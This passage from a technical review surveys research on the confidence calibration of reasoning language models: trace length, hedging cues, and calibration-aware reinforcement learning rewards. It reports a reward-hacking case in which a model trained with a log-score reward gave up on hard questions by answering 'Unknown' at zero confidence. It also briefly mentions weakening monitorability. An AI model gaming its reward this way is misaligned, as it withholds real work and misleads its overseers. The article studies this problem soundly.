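*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, April 2026) ran a broader test on newer models. It asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, mostly at three effort levels. Each model gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Because the stated confidence is fixed at 95%, a wider range indicates more doubt.

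The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Across the models, this share did not change significantly with effort, although the ranges became wider relative to the estimates. GPT-5.2 fitted the data better at medium effort than at low, but showed no clear gain from medium to high. Some apparent effects came from missing answers. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its 2,000-token budget before answering 88.8% of the questions, and the few it answered were probably easier.

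These results don't reproduce the rise in overconfidence that Mei and colleagues found, but the tasks are very different. A model can solve a GPQA question by reasoning, but it can't work out a statistic it doesn't know that way. *TRAPSBench* (2026) likewise found that a lower reasoning budget barely changed the calibration of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it tested whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions about videos, not the probabilities they state.

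Two other papers make stronger claims against long thinking than their data support. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The reports label each statement with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and the model had to guess the label without seeing it. With no thinking, it guessed 41.7% of 300 labels correctly. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with thinking budgets of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model's average label was 6% above the reports' average with no thinking and 21.3% above it at 384 tokens.

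This experiment tests how well the model judges scientific evidence, not how confident it is in its own answers. If a model labels a statement "very high confidence" when the correct label is lower, the experiment counts the label as overconfident even if the model is unsure of it. Accuracy was also lowest at a small thinking budget rather than the largest, which is hard to describe as harm from too much reasoning. Still, Gemini overrated the evidence more after a few hundred tokens of thought, both here and on a second task, where it guessed how confident cancer experts were that various substances cause cancer.

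*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that confidence eventually exceeds accuracy because a model commits to an early guess and then keeps writing text that supports it. Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, on 47 trick questions, using prompts that asked for different lengths of reasoning. But expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the reasoning budget grew, from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These results can't both be true for the same answers, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but this experiment is not usable evidence for it.

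### Natural against forced length

Without length controls, models write traces of very different lengths. Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces on GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. ECE stayed fairly stable up to about 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly for the smaller models. DeepSeek-R1's confidence fell most clearly, and its ECE remained low.

Longer traces can have lower stated confidence even though Mei and colleagues found that more effort raises confidence. For example, a model might state 90% confidence on an easy question after 1,000 tokens at low effort, and 93% after 2,000 tokens at high effort. On a hard question, it might state 60% after 8,000 tokens at low effort, and 65% after 16,000 at high effort. More effort raises confidence on each question, but longer traces have lower confidence overall because the model writes more on hard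 questions. Trace length is then a sign of difficulty, so forcing every trace to be longer would not lower confidence.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 270 questions from five factual and mathematical benchmarks and set a fixed thinking budget. If the model reached the budget, they ended the trace. If the trace was about to end sooner, they added the word "Wait" to make the model continue. They also prompted the model to keep reassessing its confidence.

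Without thinking, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 and the model answered 39% of the questions correctly. With about 200 tokens of thinking, these rose to 0.72 and 55%. On the 126 factual questions alone, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. AUROC measures discrimination, although Podolak and Verma call this improvement better calibration. Average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, so the model remained badly overconfident even when its confidence ranked answers well.

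The experiment both cuts traces short and forces them past their natural end. A budget of 100 tokens cuts most traces short, so the improvement from zero to a few hundred tokens largely reflects the difference between early and late points in a trace, and it agrees with Yoon and colleagues' results. Only budgets beyond a trace's natural end test forced thinking. In Podolak and Verma's example, a trace for a factual question ended on its own after 223 tokens.

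Beyond that point the evidence is mixed. Podolak and Verma report that AUROC on factual questions kept improving with longer budgets. Yoon and colleagues also extended finished traces on NonambigQA by adding "Wait" and found no reliable improvement in Brier score. The two studies used different measures, and only Podolak and Verma asked for continual reassessment. They tested only 126 questions, so an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.04 from the choice of questions alone. Their published intervals leave out this error because they cover only repeated runs on the same questions.

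### The conflicts that remain

The main contradiction disappears when the comparisons are considered separately. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary one, and its calibration can improve between the start and end of its trace, even if a higher effort setting raises confidence faster than accuracy on some tasks. The benefit may come mostly from the first part of the thinking. Podolak and Verma found the largest gains within a few hundred tokens, and a reasoning model at low effort may already write more than that on a difficult question. This would explain why further effort has inconsistent effects, but none of these experiments measured both ECE and AUROC on the same questions from no thinking to very long thinking.

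Results for R1-Distill-Qwen on factual questions conflict even between studies that make the same comparison. Answer format and question difficulty are the most likely causes, but neither team tested the other's questions with its own format. Differences in what was compared also don't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less reliable after solving logic puzzles while GPT-5.4 became better calibrated.

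One possible reason is that thinking strengthens a model's commitment to an answer, and commitment is only loosely related to being right. Kumaran tested this in four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and gpt-oss-120b, and found that stated confidence followed commitment more closely than correctness. If so, extra thinking would help more on tasks where it more often leads to the right answer.

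Recent models are still often more confident than they are accurate. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) reported that GPT-5.6-sol stated 90–100% confidence in almost all its answers. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 83% were correct. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated in the same condition. The test didn't vary thinking length, so it can't show whether more or less thinking would have narrowed the gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and its accuracy.

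## Can confidence be read from the wording of a trace?

Stated confidence is a single number at the end of a trace, but the trace itself may contain many signs of doubt, such as hedges ("maybe", "I think"), checks ("let me verify"), and alternatives that the model tries and abandons. Software can look for these signs in the text of a single trace, without token probabilities or hidden states.

### What hedges and alternatives contribute

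Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to edit the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in two ways, then had the model answer again from the edited versions. One edit removed or paraphrased the hedges and kept everything else as close to the original as possible. The other removed alternatives, revisions and backtracking, leaving only the steps that directly supported the final answer. The researchers checked 100 examples by hand, and more than 90% met their criteria.

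| Trace | TriviaQA: ECE / AUROC / Brier | NonambigQA: ECE / AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 / 0.782 / 0.157 | 0.195 / 0.749 / 0.241 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 / 0.837 / 0.154 | 0.262 / 0.784 / 0.263 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 / 0.734 / 0.179 | 0.341 / 0.728 / 0.320 |

Without hedges, the model was worse calibrated but better at ranking its answers. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so these differences come from the stated confidence. On TriviaQA, the model almost always stated 95% or 65%. If it used only those two values, the published figures would be consistent with it stating 95% for about 62% of its answers, with 94% of those correct, and 65% for the rest, with 38% of those correct. Most of the calibration error would then come from the 65% answers, and a simple rescaling could correct it.

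Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the use of only two confidence values. But merging confidence levels raises AUROC only if the original levels ranked the merged answers worse than chance, so the edit probably also changed which answers received low confidence. GPT-4.1 may have contributed, because it can probably answer many TriviaQA questions and could have left more doubt in the traces that were wrong.

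Removing alternatives and backtracking worsened all three measures on both question sets. On TriviaQA, the ECE was slightly higher than with no trace (0.161 against 0.150). Hedges therefore seem mainly to set the level of the model's confidence, while alternatives also help that confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The evidence about alternatives is weaker than it looks, because this edit keeps only text that supports the answer, so the model rereads a shorter and more one-sided argument. Removing the same amount of text at random would have shown how much of the effect comes from length alone.

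### Counting hedges against checks

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, turned the wording of a single trace into a score. They count the hedges, h, and the phrases that announce a check, v, and compute the hedge-to-verify ratio:

ratio = h / (v + 1)

A high ratio means that the model expressed doubts without announcing many checks. Adding 1 avoids division by zero.

Suppose a trace reads, "Maybe the train takes three hours. I'm not sure about the speed, so perhaps it takes four. Let me check: 240 km at 80 km/h is three hours." It has three hedges ("maybe", "not sure" and "perhaps") and one check, so the ratio is 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5. Without the last sentence, the ratio would be 3. If the trace contained only the calculation, the ratio would be 0. The count ignores whether the check is correct, so "let me check" followed by a wrong calculation lowers the ratio just as much.

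Models use different phrases, so each model gets its own lists of hedging and checking phrases. Several language models first propose words for hedging and checking, and the method keeps the words they agree on. It then collects phrases of one to three words that occur in at least nine of 90 traces from the model under test. An embedding model, which represents phrases as vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, sorts these phrases into hedges, checks and neither. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but Pandey and colleagues chose the cut-offs for each model by inspection.

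The full SelfDoubt score is stated confidence minus the ratio, with each measured in standard deviations from its average. For example, a trace scores 1.5 if its stated confidence is one standard deviation above average and its ratio is half a standard deviation below average.

The experiment tested seven models on BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of reasoning tasks), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The Qwen3 and gpt-oss models supplied full traces, while the three commercial models supplied only summaries. Each AUROC in the table is averaged over the three benchmarks.

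| Model | Traces without hedges | Accuracy of those traces | AUROC, ratio | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 90.3% | 0.782 | 0.646 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.7% | 96.1% | 0.756 | 0.729 | 0.788 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 30.2% | 96.1% | 0.746 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.7% | 96.6% | 0.786 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 98.1% | 0.762 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
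| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.9% | 94.8% | 0.761 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 57.1% | 0.663 | 0.590 | 0.687 |

Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 had no hedges, and 96.1% of these ended in a correct answer, compared with about 80% of all traces. Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 errors in the traces without hedges and judged only eight to be genuine. They attributed the other 46 to faulty answer keys, formatting and ambiguous questions. Counting those 46 as correct would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. But they didn't re-examine the answers marked correct or the traces with hedges, so the corrected figure isn't comparable with the 80% for all traces.

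The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.741 for semantic entropy from ten samples, and used about a tenth of the compute. A simpler combination of trace length and stated confidence reached 0.775, and the difference from the combined score was not statistically significant. The ratio helped mainly where stated confidence was a poor predictor. About nine-tenths of the average gain over stated confidence came from the two Qwen3 models and Gemini, and the ratio added almost nothing for gpt-oss-120b and Claude. The experiment did not test the two-trace sum of agreement and stated confidence, which on average did better than either signal alone in the tests by Del and colleagues.

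As a filter, the method accepts traces without hedges, then accepts any others whose combined score is above average. It answered 71% of questions with 90% accuracy when the hedge-free rule was not applied to Gemini, which had too few such traces. The April 2026 version of *SELFDOUBT* presented the method as ready for production use. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, describes it more modestly as a way to diagnose failures from a trace.

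### Hard questions or bad traces?

A model may hedge more in a trace because the question is hard or because that particular trace is going wrong. Separating these two causes requires comparing multiple traces for the same question.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, August 2026) examined 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of text and image questions. GPT-4o labelled each trace for nine behaviours. Traces that acknowledged uncertainty were correct less often than the others, by 13.9 percentage points in language models and 16.1 in vision-language models.

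To compare traces for the same question, they sampled eight solutions from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 MATH-500 problems. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between traces with and without each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Thinking version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging uncertainty | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Considering alternatives | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Correcting an earlier step | +26.7 | +7.8 |

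For the thinking version, hedging was associated with wrong answers across different questions, but it did not help distinguish right from wrong traces for the same question. This is compatible with the SelfDoubt results, which compare answers to different questions. Hedges may therefore help decide which questions to pass to a person, but not which trace to choose for a given question. However, the labels record only whether a trace contains doubt, and a count of hedges might still separate the traces. The presence of doubt is less informative for reasoning models because they express it so often. They acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary models.

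The gain from self-correction is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' finding that removing backtracking was harmful. But GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling, and may have been more likely to recognize a correction when it led to that answer. This problem is severe for another label, "confidence calibration", which GPT-4o was supposed to apply when a trace's certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. Language models were right in 99.6% of traces with this label and 20.0% of those without it. Nyandwi and colleagues treat this label as one of the best signs of success, but it probably reflects GPT-4o's knowledge of the answer.

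### Having a model read the trace

A second model can use context that a word count misses, such as whether a doubt was resolved. Podolak and Verma gave GPT-4o-mini traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had it list the candidate answers, then predict which one R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would give. They computed the entropy of this prediction, which is high when the trace leaves the final answer open. In the paper's illustration, a trace about Charles Babbage's birthplace considers London but returns to Cambridge. The second model assigns 90% to Cambridge and 10% to London, an entropy of 0.47 bits.

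When traces were about 3,400 tokens long, the reader's entropy detected wrong answers almost as well (AUROC 0.841) as the first model's stated confidence (0.851). The two scores were only moderately correlated across the 270 questions (rank correlation 0.57). Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no direct access to its uncertainty and instead summarizes the alternatives in its trace. The result shows that the trace contains enough information to produce a score about as good, but it doesn't rule out that the model has another source of information about its uncertainty.

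The test may also have leaked the correct answer to the reader. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to add the correct answer to the list of candidates if the trace didn't mention it. If the reader recognized that answer, it may have been less confident in its prediction when the trace was heading toward a different one, which would raise its AUROC.

In a method they call introspection, Mei and colleagues had a fresh copy of the same model reread the trace and state a new confidence in the original answer. They asked it to reason about its uncertainty in a neutral prompt, to find flaws in a stricter one, and to find flaws without seeing the earlier confidence in the strictest. The neutral prompt slightly raised the average ECE across GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, while both stricter prompts lowered it.

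Introspection improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, most clearly on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its answers with a confidence of 90–95%. Even the improvements don't prove that the models found real flaws. A prompt that makes an overconfident model lower all its confidence scores will reduce its ECE without improving its ranking of answers, and the paper doesn't report AUROC, which would measure that ranking. The strictest prompt raised the ECE on StrategyQA, where accuracy was already high, which is consistent with a general drop in confidence.

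Del and colleagues did measure AUROC. They gave gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B complete traces and varied the instructions for judging them.

| Source of confidence | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer, no second pass | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Judge without special guidance | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Judge told to verify the steps | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
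| Judge told to attend to hedges | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

The judge that attended to hedges did worst in all three areas, although every judge read the same traces. This seems to conflict with the SelfDoubt results. One possible reason is that most long traces contain some hedges, so a judge may give similar scores to a trace with five and a trace with fifty, which a count can separate. Attending to wording may also distract a judge from errors in the steps.

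Even the best judge was barely better than asking the model to state its confidence along with its answer. Each judge pass could take up to 60,000 tokens, so sampling a second trace is still a better use of computation.

### When the wording doesn't match the model's confidence

A trace's wording can reveal doubt only if it is linked to the model's uncertainty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, June 2026) tested that link with seven models on mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated how decisive each step sounded. The study compared these ratings with three estimates of internal confidence, including DeepConf's token confidence and a sampling test. The sampling test restarted the trace just before a step, sampled ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original step.

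Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.631 with token confidence but only 0.104 with consistency under sampling. Decisive wording was therefore a much better indicator of how predictable the text was than of whether the model would reason the same way again. Part of the higher correlation may arise because token confidence is calculated partly from the hedging words.

Training can also change how doubtful a model sounds without an equal change in its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its token confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.79. For Qwen2.5-7B, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while token confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. These models apparently learned a hesitant style along with the reasoning.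 Prompts that asked reasoning models to express their uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference on average.

Hedges can still be useful when a model hedges constantly, since it may hedge even more on questions it gets wrong. But a hedging cut-off that works for one model may then fail on another, or on the same model after further training. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their score still works when a prompt or a new model suppresses hedges or adds empty phrases about checking.

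The wording of a summary also reflects the summarizer. More than half of the Claude and Grok summaries had no hedges, compared with 18% of the full traces from the open models. Almost every Gemini summary contained a phrase counted as a hedge, but Gemini's cut-off for hedges was the loosest of the seven, so the list may have included ordinary phrases.

Any method that relies on wording also depends on the model writing down its reasoning. If a model reaches a wrong answer without doing so, its trace may contain no hedges, and SelfDoubt would accept the answer automatically. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

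## Does reinforcement learning damage calibration, and can it be repaired?

The signals discussed so far come from models that are already trained. Training can also change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and several research groups have tried to build calibration into training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives an output a reward of 1 if its final answer passes a correctness check and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model samples a group of outputs for each question. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states 99% confidence or 55%. Admitting ignorance also gets 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance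 of being right has a higher expected reward.

This reward lets stated confidence drift but doesn't directly raise it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that RLVR does favour extreme token probabilities, because a model can earn the full reward by putting all its probability on one correct trace. But spreading the probability over several correct traces would earn the same reward. Certainty is also appropriate on training questions the model always gets right, but it becomes a problem when it carries over to questions the model gets wrong.

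### Calibration before and after RLVR

Damani, Puri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some with the supporting paragraphs removed (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, July 2025). Four other teams trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics: Ma and colleagues; Fan, Gao and colleagues (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026); Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026); and Lee and Lee (*RL-ARC*, 2026). The table shows stated confidence before and after RLVR.

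| Measured by | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 40% / 63% | 0.53 / 0.37 | 0.54 / 0.50 |
| | Six other sets | 53% / 54% | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.50 |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | 46% / 57% | 0.435 / 0.372 | 0.609 / 0.532 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 59% / 64% | 0.344 / 0.315 | 0.719 / 0.732 |
| | General questions | 45% / 44% | 0.469 / 0.515 | 0.657 / 0.642 |
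| Lee and Lee | Mathematics | 56% / 67% | 0.42 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.66 |
| | General questions | 51% / 47% | 0.34 / 0.48 | 0.65 / 0.55 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | 44% / 71% | 0.472 / 0.199 | 0.644 / 0.775 |
| | Code | 46% / 50% | 0.418 / 0.315 | 0.690 / 0.721 |

ECE fell in every case on the kind of question used in training, because accuracy rose more than confidence. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, average confidence (estimated as accuracy plus ECE) rose from about 93% to nearly 100% on both HotpotQA and the other datasets. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 23 points, more than confidence did, so ECE fell. On the other datasets accuracy barely changed, so ECE rose. RLVR therefore tends to harm calibration on questions where it doesn't improve accuracy.

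Fan and colleagues' separate training runs on code are an exception. The ECE after RLVR had a standard error of 0.070 over three runs, compared with 0.005 for a method that rewards calibration. We would expect this variation if the reward does not constrain the model's stated confidence. Zeng and colleagues found that a model with added reinforcement learning was less confident than the distilled model it started from, which also suggests that confidence can drift either way.

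Token probabilities kept more information about correctness than stated confidence did. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the AUROC of token probabilities fell from 0.796 to 0.749 and their ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. After RLVR on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.72 for answer-token probabilities and 0.50 for stated confidence, although both had an ECE of about 0.37. The advantage in AUROC was smaller on unfamiliar questions (0.60 against 0.50), and it disappeared in Lee and Lee's experiment with Qwen3-8B.

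Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse. They cite a rise from 0.312 to 0.362, for token probabilities, in a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins. This measure can't exceed ECE under the paper's formula, but 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248, so they must have calculated it differently. They also report that average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, but accuracy rose by about 15 points, so the average gap between the two narrowed.

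### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence s and subtracts its squared error from the correctness reward:

reward = c − (s − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p · [1 − (1 − s)²] + (1 − p) · (−s²) = p² − (s − p)²

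The last term is zero when s = p, so reporting p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². Because p² increases with p, the model still gets more reward on average by choosing the answer more likely to be correct. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Claiming certainty about the 60% answer would lower its expected reward to 0.20.

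This result does not hold for every penalty. The log score adds ln s to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − s) when it is wrong. Reporting s = p still maximizes the expected reward for a given answer, but the penalty can change which answer has the highest expected reward. The table shows the expected reward when s = p.

| Chance of being right | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
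| Squared error (RLCR) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Twice the squared error | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Log score | 0 | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, which is more than the expected reward for an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. Doubling the weight on the squared error also rewards deliberately wrong answers over honest attempts when the chance of success is below 50%. RLCR's weight of 1 is the largest that avoids this.

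*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models learn to exploit such rewards. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with the log score, its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 39–53%, depending on difficulty, to almost zero. On HotpotQA questions with missing sources, its accuracy fell from 63% to 20% on the easy ones and from 21% to 2% on the hard ones. Some outputs were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On an easier mathematics set, accuracy fell by only two to six points. Reducing the log score to about a fifth of its original weight prevented the collapse.

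Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse in a toy prediction task but not on HotpotQA, where the log score gave 59.5% accuracy and RLCR gave 62.1%. Their model was larger, and their test questions all included both supporting paragraphs, so the test would have been less likely to reveal whether a model gives up when evidence is missing.

With the squared error, RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and raised AUROC to 0.69, with accuracy about one point below RLVR's. Its Brier score was 0.21. A model that always reported 62% confidence would have scored about 0.235, so RLCR's confidence helps only modestly to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the six other datasets, the ECE was 0.21, about half its value before training, and AUROC was 0.68. Training on mathematics instead gave an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for RLVR.

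RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Leaving out the analysis at test time raised the HotpotQA ECE only to 0.09. Prompting the RLVR model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement. RLCR worked less well on Qwen3-8B, where it lowered the HotpotQA ECE from 0.36 to 0.23.

The training algorithm can distort even a sound reward. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a model samples two forecasts for it, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the log score, 0.9 scores 0.25 higher than 0.7 when the event happens and 1.10 lower when it doesn't, so 0.7 does better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of these gaps, giving the better forecast +1 and the worse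 one −1 each time. Since 0.9 scores higher 70% of the time, training favours it.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to forecast the results of gene experiments. The ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, and accuracy was almost the same. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that the distortion can also flatten or shift a forecast, depending on how the rewards vary. Damani and colleagues left out the division, while Ma and colleagues kept it in their method.

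### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

In March 2026, Ma and colleagues objected that adding a calibration term to the reward makes the accuracy and calibration objectives conflict. They proved this for an overconfident model whose correct traces tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes correct traces more common, which raises average confidence. Training for calibration has to lower average confidence, so the two gradients point in opposing directions.

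The proof as presented treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although training for accuracy raises it. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence in its correct answers and 0.8 in its wrong ones, and half its answers are correct. Its average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 too high. If accuracy rises to 60% and the two confidence levels stay the same, average confidence rises to 0.86 but the gap shrinks to 0.26. Average confidence can never rise faster than accuracy in this way, because the two levels differ by at most 1. The theorem shows that training for accuracy and training for calibration push average confidence in different directions, but not that better accuracy makes calibration worse.

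The two signals could still interfere during training, since both change the same network. On AIME 2024, RLCR solved 32.8% of problems, compared with 42.5% for plain GRPO and 40.0% for GRPO when it also had to state its confidence. Over five mathematics tests, RLCR averaged 56.5%, while GRPO averaged 60.4% without stating confidence and 57.4% with it. Most of RLCR's average shortfall against plain GRPO therefore came from having to state confidence, not from the calibration reward.

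RLCR's formula suggests another reason for losses on hard problems. Raising the success rate from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under RLVR, but only 0.02 under RLCR if the model reports its confidence honestly. This would fit RLCR's losses on AIME and its slight gain on the easier MATH-500, although the AIME tests are small.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), gives the reasoning and answer tokens only the correctness reward. It gives the confidence tokens a penalty equal to the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the group's success rate and the individual answer's correctness. With equal weights and six correct answers out of eight, it is 0.875 for a correct answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's success rate makes the target less noisy, and individual correctness lets confidence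 differ between answers to the same question.

DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. However, Tan and colleagues point out that a penalty on absolute distance doesn't reward calibrated probabilities. If the group's success rate is 60%, the equal-weight target is 0.8 for correct answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish the two then minimizes its expected penalty by always reporting 0.8, the more common target, instead of the calibrated 0.6.

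### Changing how the model produces its confidence

RLCR and DCPO both train the model to state its confidence as a number, which it samples as text. Fan and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this wastes information, because sampling adds noise to the number and models in practice use only a few values. On code problems, half of all answers under DCPO received the highest confidence value.

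Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the answer and a written analysis, software reads the probabilities of the two tokens instead of sampling one:

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. This value varies smoothly with the network's parameters, so training can compute exactly how to change them to reduce the squared error. When the model instead samples its confidence as a number, training can only reward numbers that happened to turn out well. CREDO uses the same kind of mixed target as DCPO. It also gives more weight to answers whose correctness differed most from the model's confidence, and removing this weighting lowered accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 72.1%.

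Part of the benefit is available without new training. For models trained with GRPO, Fan and colleagues replaced the sampled confidence number with an average weighted by the probability of each digit, and AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864. The model had evidently put some probability on lower numbers for the answers it got wrong. Both readouts require token probabilities, so users of most commercial models would need the provider to report the result.

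Wang and colleagues, also in September 2026, traced the narrow range of stated confidences to the model's behavior before reinforcement learning. At that stage, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning learns only from the answers a model samples. If the model states 0.3 once in a hundred answers, a group of eight will contain no such answer 92% of the time, so training will rarely reinforce 0.3 even when it would have earned more reward. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve.

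CalibSFT fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers per question and assigns each a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). It then selects equal numbers of answers at each confidence level, so the model learns to use the whole range. The model learns confidence from all the selected answers but reasoning only from the correct ones. On its own, CalibSFT reduced ECE on general questions from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model became less overconfident without getting better at spotting its errors. Reinforcement learning with RLCR then raised AUROC to 0.713.

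In October 2026, Lee and Lee proposed RL-ARC, which has the model state a separate confidence in its reasoning, u. The reward is RLCR's minus a penalty, which is a multiple of (s − u)² when the answer is right and a multiple of u² when it is wrong. The aim is to allow high confidence only when the reasoning also seems sound.

This reward no longer makes p the best report. If both multiples are λ, the expected reward is highest at

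s = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

With λ = 0.5, the best confidence to report for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is about 0.54. Slightly understating confidence can offset overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, which may be part of why the method works. Using only the penalty for wrong answers reduced ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.20 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B but didn't improve AUROC.

### Accuracy costs and new domains

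The next table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B. The first two papers trained the model on mathematics and used general questions as the new domain, while Fan and colleagues trained it on code and used mathematics as the new domain.

| Measured by | Method | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | ECE, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| | RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.312 |
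| | DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.324 |
| | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| | CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.173 |
| Lee and Lee | RLVR | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
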